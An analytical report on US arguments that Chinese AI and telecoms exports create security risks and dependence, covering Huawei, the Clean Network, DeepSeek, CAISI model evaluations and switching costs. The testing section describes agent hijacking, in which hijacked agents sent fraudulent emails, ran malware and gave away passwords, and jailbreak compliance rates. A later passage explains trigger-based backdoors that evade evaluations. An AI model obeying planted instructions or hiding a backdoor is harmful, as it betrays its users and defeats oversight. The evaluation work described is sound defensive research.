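# How US Administrations Have Argued That Chinese AI Exports Create Dependence and Risk

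## Background: what China exports and the two US arguments against it

Chinese companies supply the rest of the world with AI technology at almost every level, from the base stations that carry data to language models. They sell some of it and give some away, including many of the most capable models that anyone can download. Since 2020, the Trump and Biden administrations have urged other governments and American companies to keep Chinese technology out of their systems, and congressional committees have made the same argument in the United States.

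US officials make two arguments against Chinese technology. The first is that it exposes its users to spying, censorship or sabotage. The second is that it is hard to give up once it is in place, which gives Beijing leverage. Officials often don't distinguish between the two arguments, which rest on different facts and call for different precautions.

### What Chinese firms supply

Engineers and officials call the layers that an AI service needs the "AI stack". A question typed into a chatbot travels over a network to a data centre, where specialised chips run a model, and the answer comes back through an application. Technical standards let parts from different makers work together.

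| Layer | What it does | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Do the arithmetic that trains and runs models | Huawei (Ascend) |
| Data centres and cloud | House the chips and rent out their use | Huawei Cloud, Alibaba Cloud |
| Networks | Carry data between users and data centres | Huawei, ZTE |
| Models | Turn an input into an answer | Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek (R1, V3), Moonshot AI (Kimi) |
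| Applications | Put a model in front of its users | DeepSeek's chat app |
| Technical standards | Fix how the parts connect | Huawei and ZTE, through proposals and patents for mobile networks |

Huawei, a Shenzhen company that made its name in telecoms equipment, covers more of these layers than any other Chinese exporter. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), points out that Huawei and its smaller rival ZTE have long built networks and data centres in poorer countries. Huawei now markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa, so a customer there can get the network, the cloud and the model from one company. Chips are the weak layer, because US export controls have left China's own developers short of computing power and China has few chips to spare for export.

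Chinese firms mostly give their AI models away as open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, which are the trained parameters that determine a model's output, then run the model on their own machines and modify it. The training data and code usually stay private, so many researchers refuse to call such models "open source". Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, publishes the Qwen family. DeepSeek, a startup that grew out of a hedge fund, shook global markets with its R1 model in January 2025. Moonshot AI, another startup, makes Kimi.

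The licences have loosened. Alibaba limited some versions of its 2024 model, Qwen2.5, to research, and DeepSeek at first restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. In 2025 both companies released stronger models, Qwen3 and R1, under standard licences that permit almost any use. Under the one condition Moonshot kept for Kimi K2, a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. Models that are free to download can still be expensive to run. The smallest Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion parameters and could fit on a phone, whereas Kimi K2 has a trillion and needs powerful servers.

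Meinhardt and colleagues collected the available figures on uptake. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, against 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of the newly adapted models on the site were based on Chinese models. Nobody knows how many of the downloads ended up in daily use, because a copy on a private server sends back no usage data. Some adoption is better documented. For example, Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen3 as the base for its flagship language model. Chinese developers hope that free models will draw users to their paid products, which for Alibaba chiefly means its cloud services.

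### The Digital Silk Road and China's stated purpose

Much of this trade is called the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Beijing announced it in 2015 with what Kurlantzick, in *China's Digital Silk Road*, calls a "loose mandate". It combines aid and political support for recipient countries with support for Chinese exporters, including Huawei. According to China Media Project's *Digital Silk Road*, the phrase became common in official Chinese usage from October 2015. A 2016 State Council plan promised an "Online Silk Road" with cross-border links to Southeast Asia. In 2017, President Xi Jinping used the term in a speech at the Belt and Road Forum and listed AI among the fields for cooperation.

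Chinese policy documents give little support to the common foreign view that the Digital Silk Road is a single strategy directed from Beijing. *The Digital Silk Road between National Rhetoric and Provincial Ambitions* draws on 31 national and 130 provincial documents and finds that the central government issued a burst of early policies and then largely dropped the subject. Provincial governments used the label to justify their own digital plans, most of which achieved little. These findings weaken the idea of a master plan more than they weaken the worry about dependence, since a national phone network is just as hard to replace whether the central government or a company arranged the deal.

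China's government says its purpose is to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave the fullest early statement of this aim in September 2024, when he announced an "AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All". *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024) promised ten actions under five headings: digital infrastructure, the use of AI in industry (including open-source communities), training, data and language resources, and safety. The most concrete pledge was to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Wang also said AI must not become "a tool for maintaining hegemony", a phrase Chinese diplomats generally aim at the United States.

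Later statements have taken the same position. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) called AI "an international public good". In July 2026 Xi announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and presented it as a response to the Global South's call, according to People's Daily's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Three months later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that every country has a right to the "foundational capabilities for independent AI development", in remarks published in People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

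China thus says it is offering independence, while American officials say its customers will become dependent. Meinhardt and colleagues read the Chinese position as an implicit contrast with US export controls and closed American models. They also note that wide use of Chinese models on Chinese-run infrastructure would bring China business and perhaps political influence. Both accounts of China's purpose can be true. Infrastructure, for example, is the first item on Wang's list of help for developing countries, and Huawei sells it.

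### Security and dependence

The security argument is that Chinese technology harms its users while they use it, through data access, surveillance, censorship or sabotage. The dependence argument is that Chinese technology becomes hard to replace, which gives China leverage over its users. The switching cost is the money, time and service lost in replacing a supplier.

A hospital could download a Qwen model and run it on its own servers to summarise patients' notes. No data would go to China, and the model would work just as well without an internet connection. But the staff might then spend a year training it further on local records, linking it to the hospital's software and checking its summaries for dangerous mistakes. To replace Qwen, they would have to repeat much of that work, including the safety checks.

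If a hospital's doctors paste the same notes into DeepSeek's app, the notes come under the company's control and may be sent to China, where the government could obtain them by legal or other means. But the hospital has built nothing around the app, and its doctors can stop using it at any time, although they cannot retrieve the notes they have already sent.

So a buyer can have either problem without the other, or both. A hospital that rents a DeepSeek model from Huawei's cloud, over a Huawei network, sends its data to a Chinese firm and would have several layers to replace if it switched suppliers. Meinhardt and colleagues argue more generally that dependence varies with how much of the stack a supplier bundles together. It is therefore more useful for a buyer to start by asking who runs the servers and what would have to change if the supplier left than by asking whether the product is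 Chinese.

The hospital with its own servers still has some security worries. Developers must follow Chinese content rules to offer a model legally in China, and the effects of those rules remain in the weights when others download them, although testers have found such restrictions fairly easy to remove. Another fear is deliberate backdoors, which are hidden flaws that let an outsider control or sabotage a system. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues wrote that there was no verified evidence of one in an advanced AI system.

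A high switching cost gives a supplier leverage only if the supplier can also threaten to withhold something. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms, and the company cannot switch off a copy on someone else's server. It could withhold the next version, whereas a cloud provider can cut off the service itself. If the hospital would otherwise have used an American model that runs only on its maker's servers, downloading Qwen may have left it less dependent on a foreign company.

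### Who speaks for the United States

"Washington" refers to several institutions with different powers. The White House sets policy for the executive branch through presidential orders and strategies, such as the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The State Department makes the US case to other governments, most visibly in 2020 through the Clean Network. That programme ranged from undersea cables to phone apps, as Fidler noted in *The Clean Network Program*. The Commerce Department controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. The department also houses the government's AI testing centre.

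Congressional committees can demand documents, hold hearings and publish findings, but their reports don't change the law or commit the president to anything. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is even further removed from the executive branch. Congress created it in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, and congressional leaders appoint its twelve members. It can only make recommendations. Foreign readers easily mistake a committee's warning for government policy, though such warnings sometimes become policy years later, as happened with Huawei.

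### The 2012 House report on Huawei and ZTE

Congress made the first full statement of the American case in October 2012, during the Obama administration. The year before, Huawei had published an open letter denying any security problem and asking the US government to investigate. The House Intelligence Committee opened an inquiry into Huawei and ZTE in November 2011. By the committee's account, investigators interviewed officials at both companies' headquarters in February and April 2012, and several members met senior executives in Hong Kong in May. At an open hearing that September, Chinese executives testified before Congress for the first time.

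The committee asked who owned and controlled the two firms, what ties they had to the Chinese government, military and Communist Party, how much state banks financed them, and what business they did in the United States and Iran. It found the answers unsatisfactory. Huawei, for instance, acknowledged that it had an internal Communist Party committee but would not explain what that body did or who sat on it.

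Rogers and Ruppersberger (2012), the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat, argued in *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* that China had the means, opportunity and motive to use telecoms companies for malicious ends, and that Chinese law would oblige Huawei and ZTE to cooperate if the state asked. Inspecting the equipment could not remove the risk, they argued, because network gear is too complex and changes too often. They found that neither firm had supplied enough evidence to allay these concerns, and concluded that the two could not "be trusted to be free of foreign state influence". They recommended that the government keep Huawei and ZTE parts out of its sensitive systems and block the firms from buying American companies, and they urged private network operators to find other vendors.

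The public evidence was thin and included no documented case of either firm spying on an American customer. Rogers and Ruppersberger documented evasive answers at length and passed on claims by current and former Huawei employees about bribery, immigration offences and copyright infringement, none of which is espionage. They also said American companies had seen "odd or alerting incidents" with the equipment, but gave no details. The committee did not carry out a full technical review of the products, and it put further material in a classified annex.

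Huawei replied in a statement carried by SecurityWeek that the committee had relied on "rumors and speculations", and complained that the chairman had warned American businesses against the company before the inquiry began. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. The complaint about evidence is fair if the committee meant to prove wrongdoing. The report holds up better as advice to buyers, since a phone company doesn't need proof of wrongdoing before it declines to build a network on a supplier's equipment. The flaw in the reasoning is that no Chinese company can clear itself by good conduct if the decisive fact is what Chinese law could compel. The same reasoning applies to every Chinese cloud service and AI app that came later.

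Dependence was only a small part of the argument in 2012. Rogers and Ruppersberger worried that consumers relied on a handful of equipment makers, mainly because one compromised supplier could then do widespread damage. The cost of removing Chinese equipment became a central theme only after carriers had bought it. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party drew the parallel with AI models in a joint report in November 2026.

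### Main steps, 2012 to November 2026

- October 2012: The House Intelligence Committee warns American companies against Huawei and ZTE.
- 2015: China announces the Digital Silk Road.
- May 2019: The Commerce Department puts Huawei on its Entity List, so that American firms need a licence to supply it.
- March 2020: A new US law sets up payments to small carriers that replace Huawei and ZTE equipment.
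- April 2020: The State Department announces its 5G Clean Path for networks serving US diplomatic sites.
- August 2020: Secretary of State Mike Pompeo widens the effort into the Clean Network.
- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of chipmaking equipment.
- September 2024: Wang Yi announces China's AI capacity-building plan.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI diffusion rule, and DeepSeek releases R1 days later.
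- May 2025: The Trump administration rescinds the diffusion rule.
- July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, and China publishes its own global plan three days later.
- April 2026: Two House committees begin investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI models.
- July 2026: Xi Jinping announces the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.
- November 2026: The two House committees publish their report on Chinese open-weight models.

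## The security argument: data access, surveillance and censorship

American officials base the security argument on Chinese law. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to assist state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. A supplier has technical access to the systems it builds, and more to those it operates, and the officials argue that Beijing would use that access. Because a request would be secret and could come years after the sale, passing an inspection today does little to rule out later misuse. On this reasoning, buyers should judge a vendor by its home jurisdiction, regardless of product test results.

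Lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches. Zhong Lun, a Beijing firm that Huawei hired, told the US telecoms regulator in 2018 that no Chinese statute lets the state order a manufacturer to plant backdoors, and that the intelligence law does not bind Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. Article 8 partly supports this reading because it requires the intelligence agencies to respect lawful rights and interests. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording hardly matters, because a Chinese company has no independent court in which to resist the security services. If Clarke is right, the 2017 law changed less than American speeches about it suggest, and the House Intelligence Committee had already made much the same claim about Chinese law in 2012. Outsiders don't know how often the state asks exporters for such help, or what happens to a firm that stalls.

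The United States has compulsory powers of its own. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies compel American providers to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A court supervises the programme and companies can challenge orders, which is a real difference from China. But these safeguards mainly protect Americans, so a ministry in Nairobi choosing between American and Chinese AI is partly deciding which government's access to its data it minds less.

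### The Clean Network

The State Department turned the argument into a programme in 2020. Its 5G Clean Path, announced in April, required mobile traffic entering or leaving American diplomatic sites to avoid equipment from "untrusted vendors", the department's term for suppliers that a government such as China's can compel to act for it. On 5 August, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo added five lines of effort:

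- Clean Carrier: keep Chinese phone companies from connecting to American networks.
- Clean Store: remove untrusted Chinese apps from American app stores.
- Clean Apps: keep American and other trusted apps off Huawei's phones and out of its app store.
- Clean Cloud: keep Americans' sensitive data and companies' research off clouds run by firms such as Alibaba.
- Clean Cable: stop China from tapping undersea cables.

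Four of the five Clean Network initiatives would limit Chinese access to data. The fifth, Clean Apps, called for removing American apps from Huawei's app store, which does nothing to protect the phone's user. Pompeo justified it by saying that American companies should not partner with a human rights abuser. The policy also made Huawei's phones less attractive to buy.

Washington sometimes offered governments money to join the Clean Network. In January 2021 the US International Development Finance Corporation, the government's overseas investment bank, signed a framework agreement with Ecuador for up to $3.5 billion. The money would help Ecuador pay down its debts to China, and Ecuador would join the Clean Network in return. Ecuador was heavily indebted, so it had good reason to sign whether or not it found the security argument convincing. It restructured its Chinese loans with the lenders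 in 2022.

By the end of Trump's first term, the State Department counted more than 50 countries and about 180 telecoms companies in the Clean Network. Herman and O'Brien later counted only eight countries that had joined the American ban on Huawei, and more than 90 that had signed up with the company. The State Department's count could include governments that had endorsed trusted suppliers in general terms without passing any law against Huawei. A contract with Huawei does not prove that a government dismissed the American warning, since it may have weighed the risk and decided that it needed a cheap network more. Still, eight is probably closer than 50 to the number of governments that accepted a vendor's home country as the deciding factor.

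The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, warned that letting governments decide on political grounds which networks may connect would fragment the internet. China responded in September 2020 with a Global Initiative on Data Security, under which states would promise not to make their companies store foreign data at home or hand over data held abroad without permission. The promise directly addresses the American complaint, but the initiative included no way to check whether states kept it.

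### Huawei in Africa

Two sets of press reports from Africa provide the best-known test of the premises. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing unnamed insiders, reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night from 2012 to 2017. China had paid for the building, and Huawei had supplied much of its computing equipment. China called the story absurd, the African Union's leadership denied it, and Huawei denied any part in a leak. In 2019 the African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei. If the report is right, it shows large-scale Chinese access to a customer's data, but it does not establish who set up the transfers or whether Huawei knew.

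The second case is more detailed about what Huawei's staff did but less connected to Beijing. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan security officers access the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician, and that police then stopped rallies he was planning. It also reported that Huawei technicians in Zambia had helped the authorities find and arrest bloggers who ran an opposition news site. Huawei rejected the allegations as unfounded. The Journal found no evidence that the Chinese government or Huawei's executives in China knew of the work, nor did it find that anything particular to Huawei's technology had made it possible.

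Even if accurate, the Uganda and Zambia reports describe Huawei helping government customers spy on their own citizens at those governments' request. They do not support the claim that Beijing uses Huawei to spy on its customers. A warning that China may read official messages will not deter a government that wants to spy on the opposition.

*The New Big Brother*, a July 2020 report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued that China was spreading "digital authoritarianism" by exporting surveillance tools along with the training and rules to go with them. It drew on cases such as Venezuela, Ecuador and Zimbabwe, and criticised the Trump administration for failing to offer a coherent response. The report spoke for neither the full committee nor the administration, but it widened the security argument beyond Chinese spying by focusing on repression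 by China's customers.

Buyers' demand for surveillance technology complicates that wider argument. Uganda's police paid $126 million for a Huawei camera system and defended it as a way to fight crime. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found in 2019 that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. A ban on Huawei might therefore move some orders to other suppliers. The ban would still matter if Chinese firms offered lower prices or easier credit, or asked fewer questions about use, and the staff's case is stronger when it rests on those differences.

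Public evidence that Huawei builds backdoors into its equipment is also limited. A British government centre spent years examining Huawei's products, and its oversight board reported serious defects in the company's software engineering in 2019. British officials said they did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. In 2020 American officials told allies that Huawei could secretly access mobile networks through the interfaces that carriers provide for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials published no technical evidence. Intelligence agencies have reasons to keep such evidence secret, but a foreign government then has to take the claim on trust. Excluding Huawei also does not guarantee protection from Chinese spying, because Chinese state hackers broke into several large American carriers in the Salt Typhoon campaign, disclosed in 2024.

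### DeepSeek's app

The argument moved to AI when DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in the United States in January 2025. The following month, Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers had found disguised code in the chatbot's web login page that could send some login information to China Mobile, a state-owned phone company barred from operating in the United States. DeepSeek acknowledged in its privacy policy that it stored data on servers in China.

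The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) built its April report on DeepSeek around these facts. It listed what the app collected, including chat histories, device details and the way a person types, and added that the app used tracking tools from ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent and sent much of its data without proper encryption. DeepSeek admits that it stores data in China, but the evidence for a link to China Mobile is weaker. The committee conceded that the extent of transmission "remains unconfirmed", yet on the same page it called the app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". It gave no example of Chinese intelligence obtaining a user's chats. That hardly matters for an official with secrets in those chats, because the data is within reach of Chinese law and the official would never learn of a request.

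The committee also charged that DeepSeek censors its answers. According to reports the committee cited, DeepSeek altered or suppressed answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases without telling users. The committee said that a filter removes answers before the user sees them and that the model's training biases what it writes. The Chinese content rules behind both practices require AI output to reflect "core socialist values".

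The committee recommended banning Chinese-origin models from federal procurement and government devices. The ban would cover downloaded models as well as the app, although the evidence about data transfers concerned only the website and app. The committee's two remaining findings were that DeepSeek had probably copied American models and appeared to run on restricted Nvidia chips. These findings concern harm to American companies and export policy more than harm to users.

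### Testing the models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has since tested Chinese models directly. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI is responsible for evaluating Chinese models and looking for security flaws and "malign foreign influence". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies.

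One set of tests measured "agent hijacking". An AI agent is a model that can act for its user, for example by reading email or running programs. CAISI defines hijacking as an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read, to make it follow them instead of the user's. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

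The results show a defect that a developer can fix. An agent that obeys planted instructions will obey a criminal's as readily as a Chinese spy's, so the danger does not depend on the intelligence law or on anyone's intentions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a broader conclusion, taking the results to show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

A later Chinese model resisted hijacking much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, reports that none of 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, succeeded against the model. An automated system that generated new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, though fewer than against closed American ones. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. Its record on dangerous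 requests was mixed, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so a buyer who relied only on Washington's view of the company would have missed the improvement in resistance to hijacking.

CAISI's figures on censorship are lower than the House committee's. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's V3.1 matched misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated such narratives four times as often as American models did. CAISI's figures count misleading claims that DeepSeek repeated, whereas the committee's 85% also covers answers that DeepSeek withheld.

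Language made a larger difference in CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On sensitive subjects, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and a minimal share in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The results suggest that the censorship argument is strongest for Chinese speakers abroad and fairly weak for a ministry in Peru or Egypt. Such a ministry might also want to know how far American models repeat American official narratives, but that is outside the task the Action Plan gave CAISI.

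### The September 2026 advisory

American security agencies have recently focused more on how Chinese companies build their models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a common technique, but the agencies said these firms had used proxies to evade American companies' restrictions and that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Their main recommendations were that American AI companies detect such campaigns, subtly degrade the answers they give suspected copiers, and share intelligence.

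The advisory is therefore mainly about theft, and a foreign buyer could accept all of it and still consider the resulting model safe to use. The White House has offered one link between theft and safety. In an April 2026 memorandum quoted in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". The State Department asked its diplomats to raise distillation with other governments, as Collins reported for TechRadar. DeepSeek's poor scores in 2025 are consistent with Kratsios's claim but don't show that distillation caused them. GLM-5.2 fits the claim less well, because NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Z.ai of copying from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a large scale, yet its model resisted hijacking better than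 its open-weight rivals.

### Running the weights at home

Many organisations that use Chinese models never send a prompt to a Chinese company, and this affects which risks apply to them. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States.

| Risk | Developer's app or Chinese-run cloud | User's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, or Beijing through it, reads prompts and files | Present | No direct route |
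| A filter deletes answers | Present | Gone, because the filter is outside the model |
| Training has biased the answers | Present | Remains unless someone retrains the model |
| An agent obeys planted instructions | Present | Remains, to a degree that varies by model |
| The developer changes the model without notice | Present | Gone |
| The model contains a hidden flaw | Possible | Possible, though the user can limit what the model can reach |

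The House chairmen who investigated Airbnb acknowledged that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Data can still leak in other ways. For example, an agent on a private server may have access to email and passwords, which it can send out if someone hijacks it. The best protection, for American models as well, is to restrict what the agent can open and where it can send data.

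Downloadable models also create risks for people who never install them. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee pointed to break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Anyone with enough computing power can remove the safeguards from open weights. This is a reason to worry about the release of such models, whoever makes them, but a bank cannot protect itself from this kind of attack by refusing to use DeepSeek.

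The chairmen's remaining argument, which resembles the one about Huawei in 2012, is that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A developer could in principle build in a backdoor by training a model to behave well until a rare cue appears. Testers might never try that cue, so passing a test does not rule out a backdoor. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

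The importance of this uncertainty depends on what the model is used for. A hidden flaw would do little harm in a model that summarises restaurant reviews, but it could be disastrous in software that controls a power grid, where the operator can also afford to pay more for a supplier it trusts. The chairmen's recommendations partly reflect this difference. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and have Chinese models evaluated systematically. The proposed ban on contract work is broader than the security evidence supports, since it would cover even trivial tasks on American servers.

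## The dependence argument: low prices, switching costs and leverage

Vice President JD Vance gave foreign leaders the Trump administration's clearest statement of the dependence argument in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025). He reminded them of the cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment that authoritarian states had exported, and said that partnering with such states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He named no country, but his examples point to China.

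Vance stated a conclusion and left most of the reasoning out. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. State support lets Chinese firms sell below what their rivals can match.
2. Buyers build their own systems and routines around the technology.
3. Removing it then takes years and costs a lot.
4. The supplier, or Beijing through the supplier, can therefore raise prices, change the terms or withhold access.

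The first three claims can be true even if the last is false, because a supplier with nothing to withhold gains no leverage from high switching costs.

Vance added the Silicon Valley adage that people who aren't paying for a product are the product. The adage describes services that make money from their users' data, so it belongs to the security argument. It applies far better to DeepSeek's app than to a copy of Qwen running on a company's own server.

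### What it cost to remove Huawei

Huawei's record supports the claims that Chinese technology is hard to remove once embedded. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee acknowledge that small and rural American carriers kept buying Huawei and ZTE equipment after the 2012 House report because it was affordable and it worked. Congress created a programme to pay for removal in March 2020 and gave it $1.9 billion that December, but the carriers' approved costs came to $4.98 billion. The telecoms regulator could therefore cover only about 40% of each claim until Congress provided the remaining $3 billion in December 2024. Congress thus caused some of the delay that officials now cite as a warning.

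Britain had a similar experience. In July 2020 it ordered carriers to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that this would cost up to £2 billion and delay the country's 5G rollout by two to three years.

In both countries the government decided to remove equipment that still worked. Huawei had not raised its prices or threatened to stop maintaining the networks. Britain had approved a limited role for the company six months earlier. It reversed that decision after new American export controls cut Huawei off from chips and made its future supply unreliable. The bills show that switching costs are high, but they are not evidence that China used those costs as leverage.

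China has put pressure on governments over Huawei in another way. In December 2019, its ambassador to Germany warned of consequences if Berlin excluded the company, and mentioned German car sales in China. The threat relied on the size of the Chinese market, so Beijing could also make it to a country with no Huawei base stations.

State support is also well documented, though its size is disputed. The Wall Street Journal calculated in 2019 that Huawei had received or could draw on as much as $75 billion in credit, tax relief and other help, a figure Huawei rejected. For poorer countries, the financing often mattered more than the price, because Chinese state banks would lend governments the money to buy the network.

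### Debt and bargaining power

Ethiopia's experience shows that such a deal can make a buyer dependent on one supplier, and that the buyer can later reduce that dependence. In 2006 ZTE arranged about $1.5 billion in credit for the state phone company, which then made ZTE its main supplier without an open tender. When Ethiopia expanded the network again in 2013, it split the work between ZTE and Huawei. A year later, after a dispute with ZTE over the cost of upgrading older equipment, it gave part of ZTE's share to the Swedish company Ericsson. Iginio Gagliardone, a media scholar in Johannesburg who studied the Ethiopian network, found that Chinese loans had let the government extend phone and internet access while keeping the state monopoly that Western donors wanted it to give up. This served the government's own plan, but not necessarily Ethiopians who wanted a choice of provider.

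Other leaders have described Chinese suppliers as a way to gain freedom of action. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, said in 2019 that his country could not let a quarrel between the United States and China hold back its economy, and backed Huawei as a way to get 5G. Malaysia's then prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, accepted that Huawei might spy but asked what there was in Malaysia to spy on. Senegal's president, Macky Sall, cited digital sovereignty in 2021 when he ordered the government to move its data from foreign servers to a new national data centre, which Huawei had equipped and a Chinese loan had paid for.

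Politicians who signed such deals have reasons to praise them, so what governments buy is better evidence. Malaysia chose Ericsson to build its first 5G network in 2021, and the carrier U Mobile later chose Huawei and ZTE for a second one. A middle-income country that several suppliers want as a customer can use their competing offers to negotiate better terms. A poorer government that only one bank will lend to has less bargaining power, whichever country the bank comes from.

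Some critics accuse China of lending countries more than they can repay in order to extract strategic concessions. The Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney popularised the term "debt-trap diplomacy" for this claim in 2017, and Vice President Mike Pence made the same accusation in 2018. Both cited Sri Lanka, which had leased its Hambantota port to a Chinese company for 99 years.

Most researchers who have examined the Sri Lankan case reject that account. Deborah Brautigam of Johns Hopkins University and Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School argued in 2021 that Sri Lanka's debt crisis came mainly from borrowing on international bond markets. Sri Lanka used the $1.1 billion from the lease to shore up its foreign reserves, and it still owed the Chinese loans for the port afterwards. Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, traced the project to Sri Lankan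 politicians who wanted it for their own reasons. Brautigam and her colleagues studied Chinese loans to Africa from 2000 to 2019 and found no case in which China had seized an asset.

In 2021, Anna Gelpern and colleagues published an analysis of 100 Chinese loan contracts with 24 countries. Many contained strict secrecy clauses, and every contract in the sample from the state-owned China Development Bank let the lender treat a break in diplomatic relations as a default. Overall, the evidence is against a plan to trap countries in debt and take their ports, but it does show that the lender wrote political conditions into its loans. A government that borrowed to buy a Huawei network would still owe the money after replacing it.

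### Why Chinese models are cheap

Downloading an AI model requires no loan and is usually free. Luong (2026) compared what developers charge customers to use their models in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the two had the same score on a widely used index of model ability.

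State support partly explains the low prices. Luong notes that Chinese authorities subsidise access to models, and that three regions have offered to cut data centres' power bills by as much as half. The House chairmen add that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

But Luong also gives commercial reasons for the low prices. Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software, which pushes prices down at home, and a chip shortage has led Chinese engineers to design models that need less computing. Kimi K2, for example, uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. China's main cloud providers together invested less than $40 billion in 2025, while four American technology giants invested at least $350 billion. OpenAI has also run large losses, which private investors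 have covered.

Subsidies matter even less to a company that runs the weights itself. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, so discounted electricity in Inner Mongolia doesn't lower its bill. Airbnb does benefit from any support Alibaba received for training the models, but that money is already spent and nobody can charge Airbnb for it later.

Luong's main argument is that adoption leads to more adoption. When a developer releases a model openly, others adapt it and publish their versions. The original developer and its rivals learn from those versions, and the next release attracts more users. By the end of 2025, outside developers had published more than 100,000 adaptations of Qwen on Hugging Face, making it the largest model family on the site. Luong describes a similar feedback loop in China's factories, where the use of cheap models produces industrial data that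 companies can use to improve the next models.

This argument explains how Chinese developers could gain on American ones, but it is weaker as an account of dependence. American companies can use a published adaptation of Qwen just as Alibaba can, and a private copy sends nothing back to Alibaba. The factory loop depends on China's own manufacturers, so foreign users contribute little to it. But as foreign engineers get used to a model family's quirks and toolmakers support it first, its next version gains an advantage over an equally good rival.

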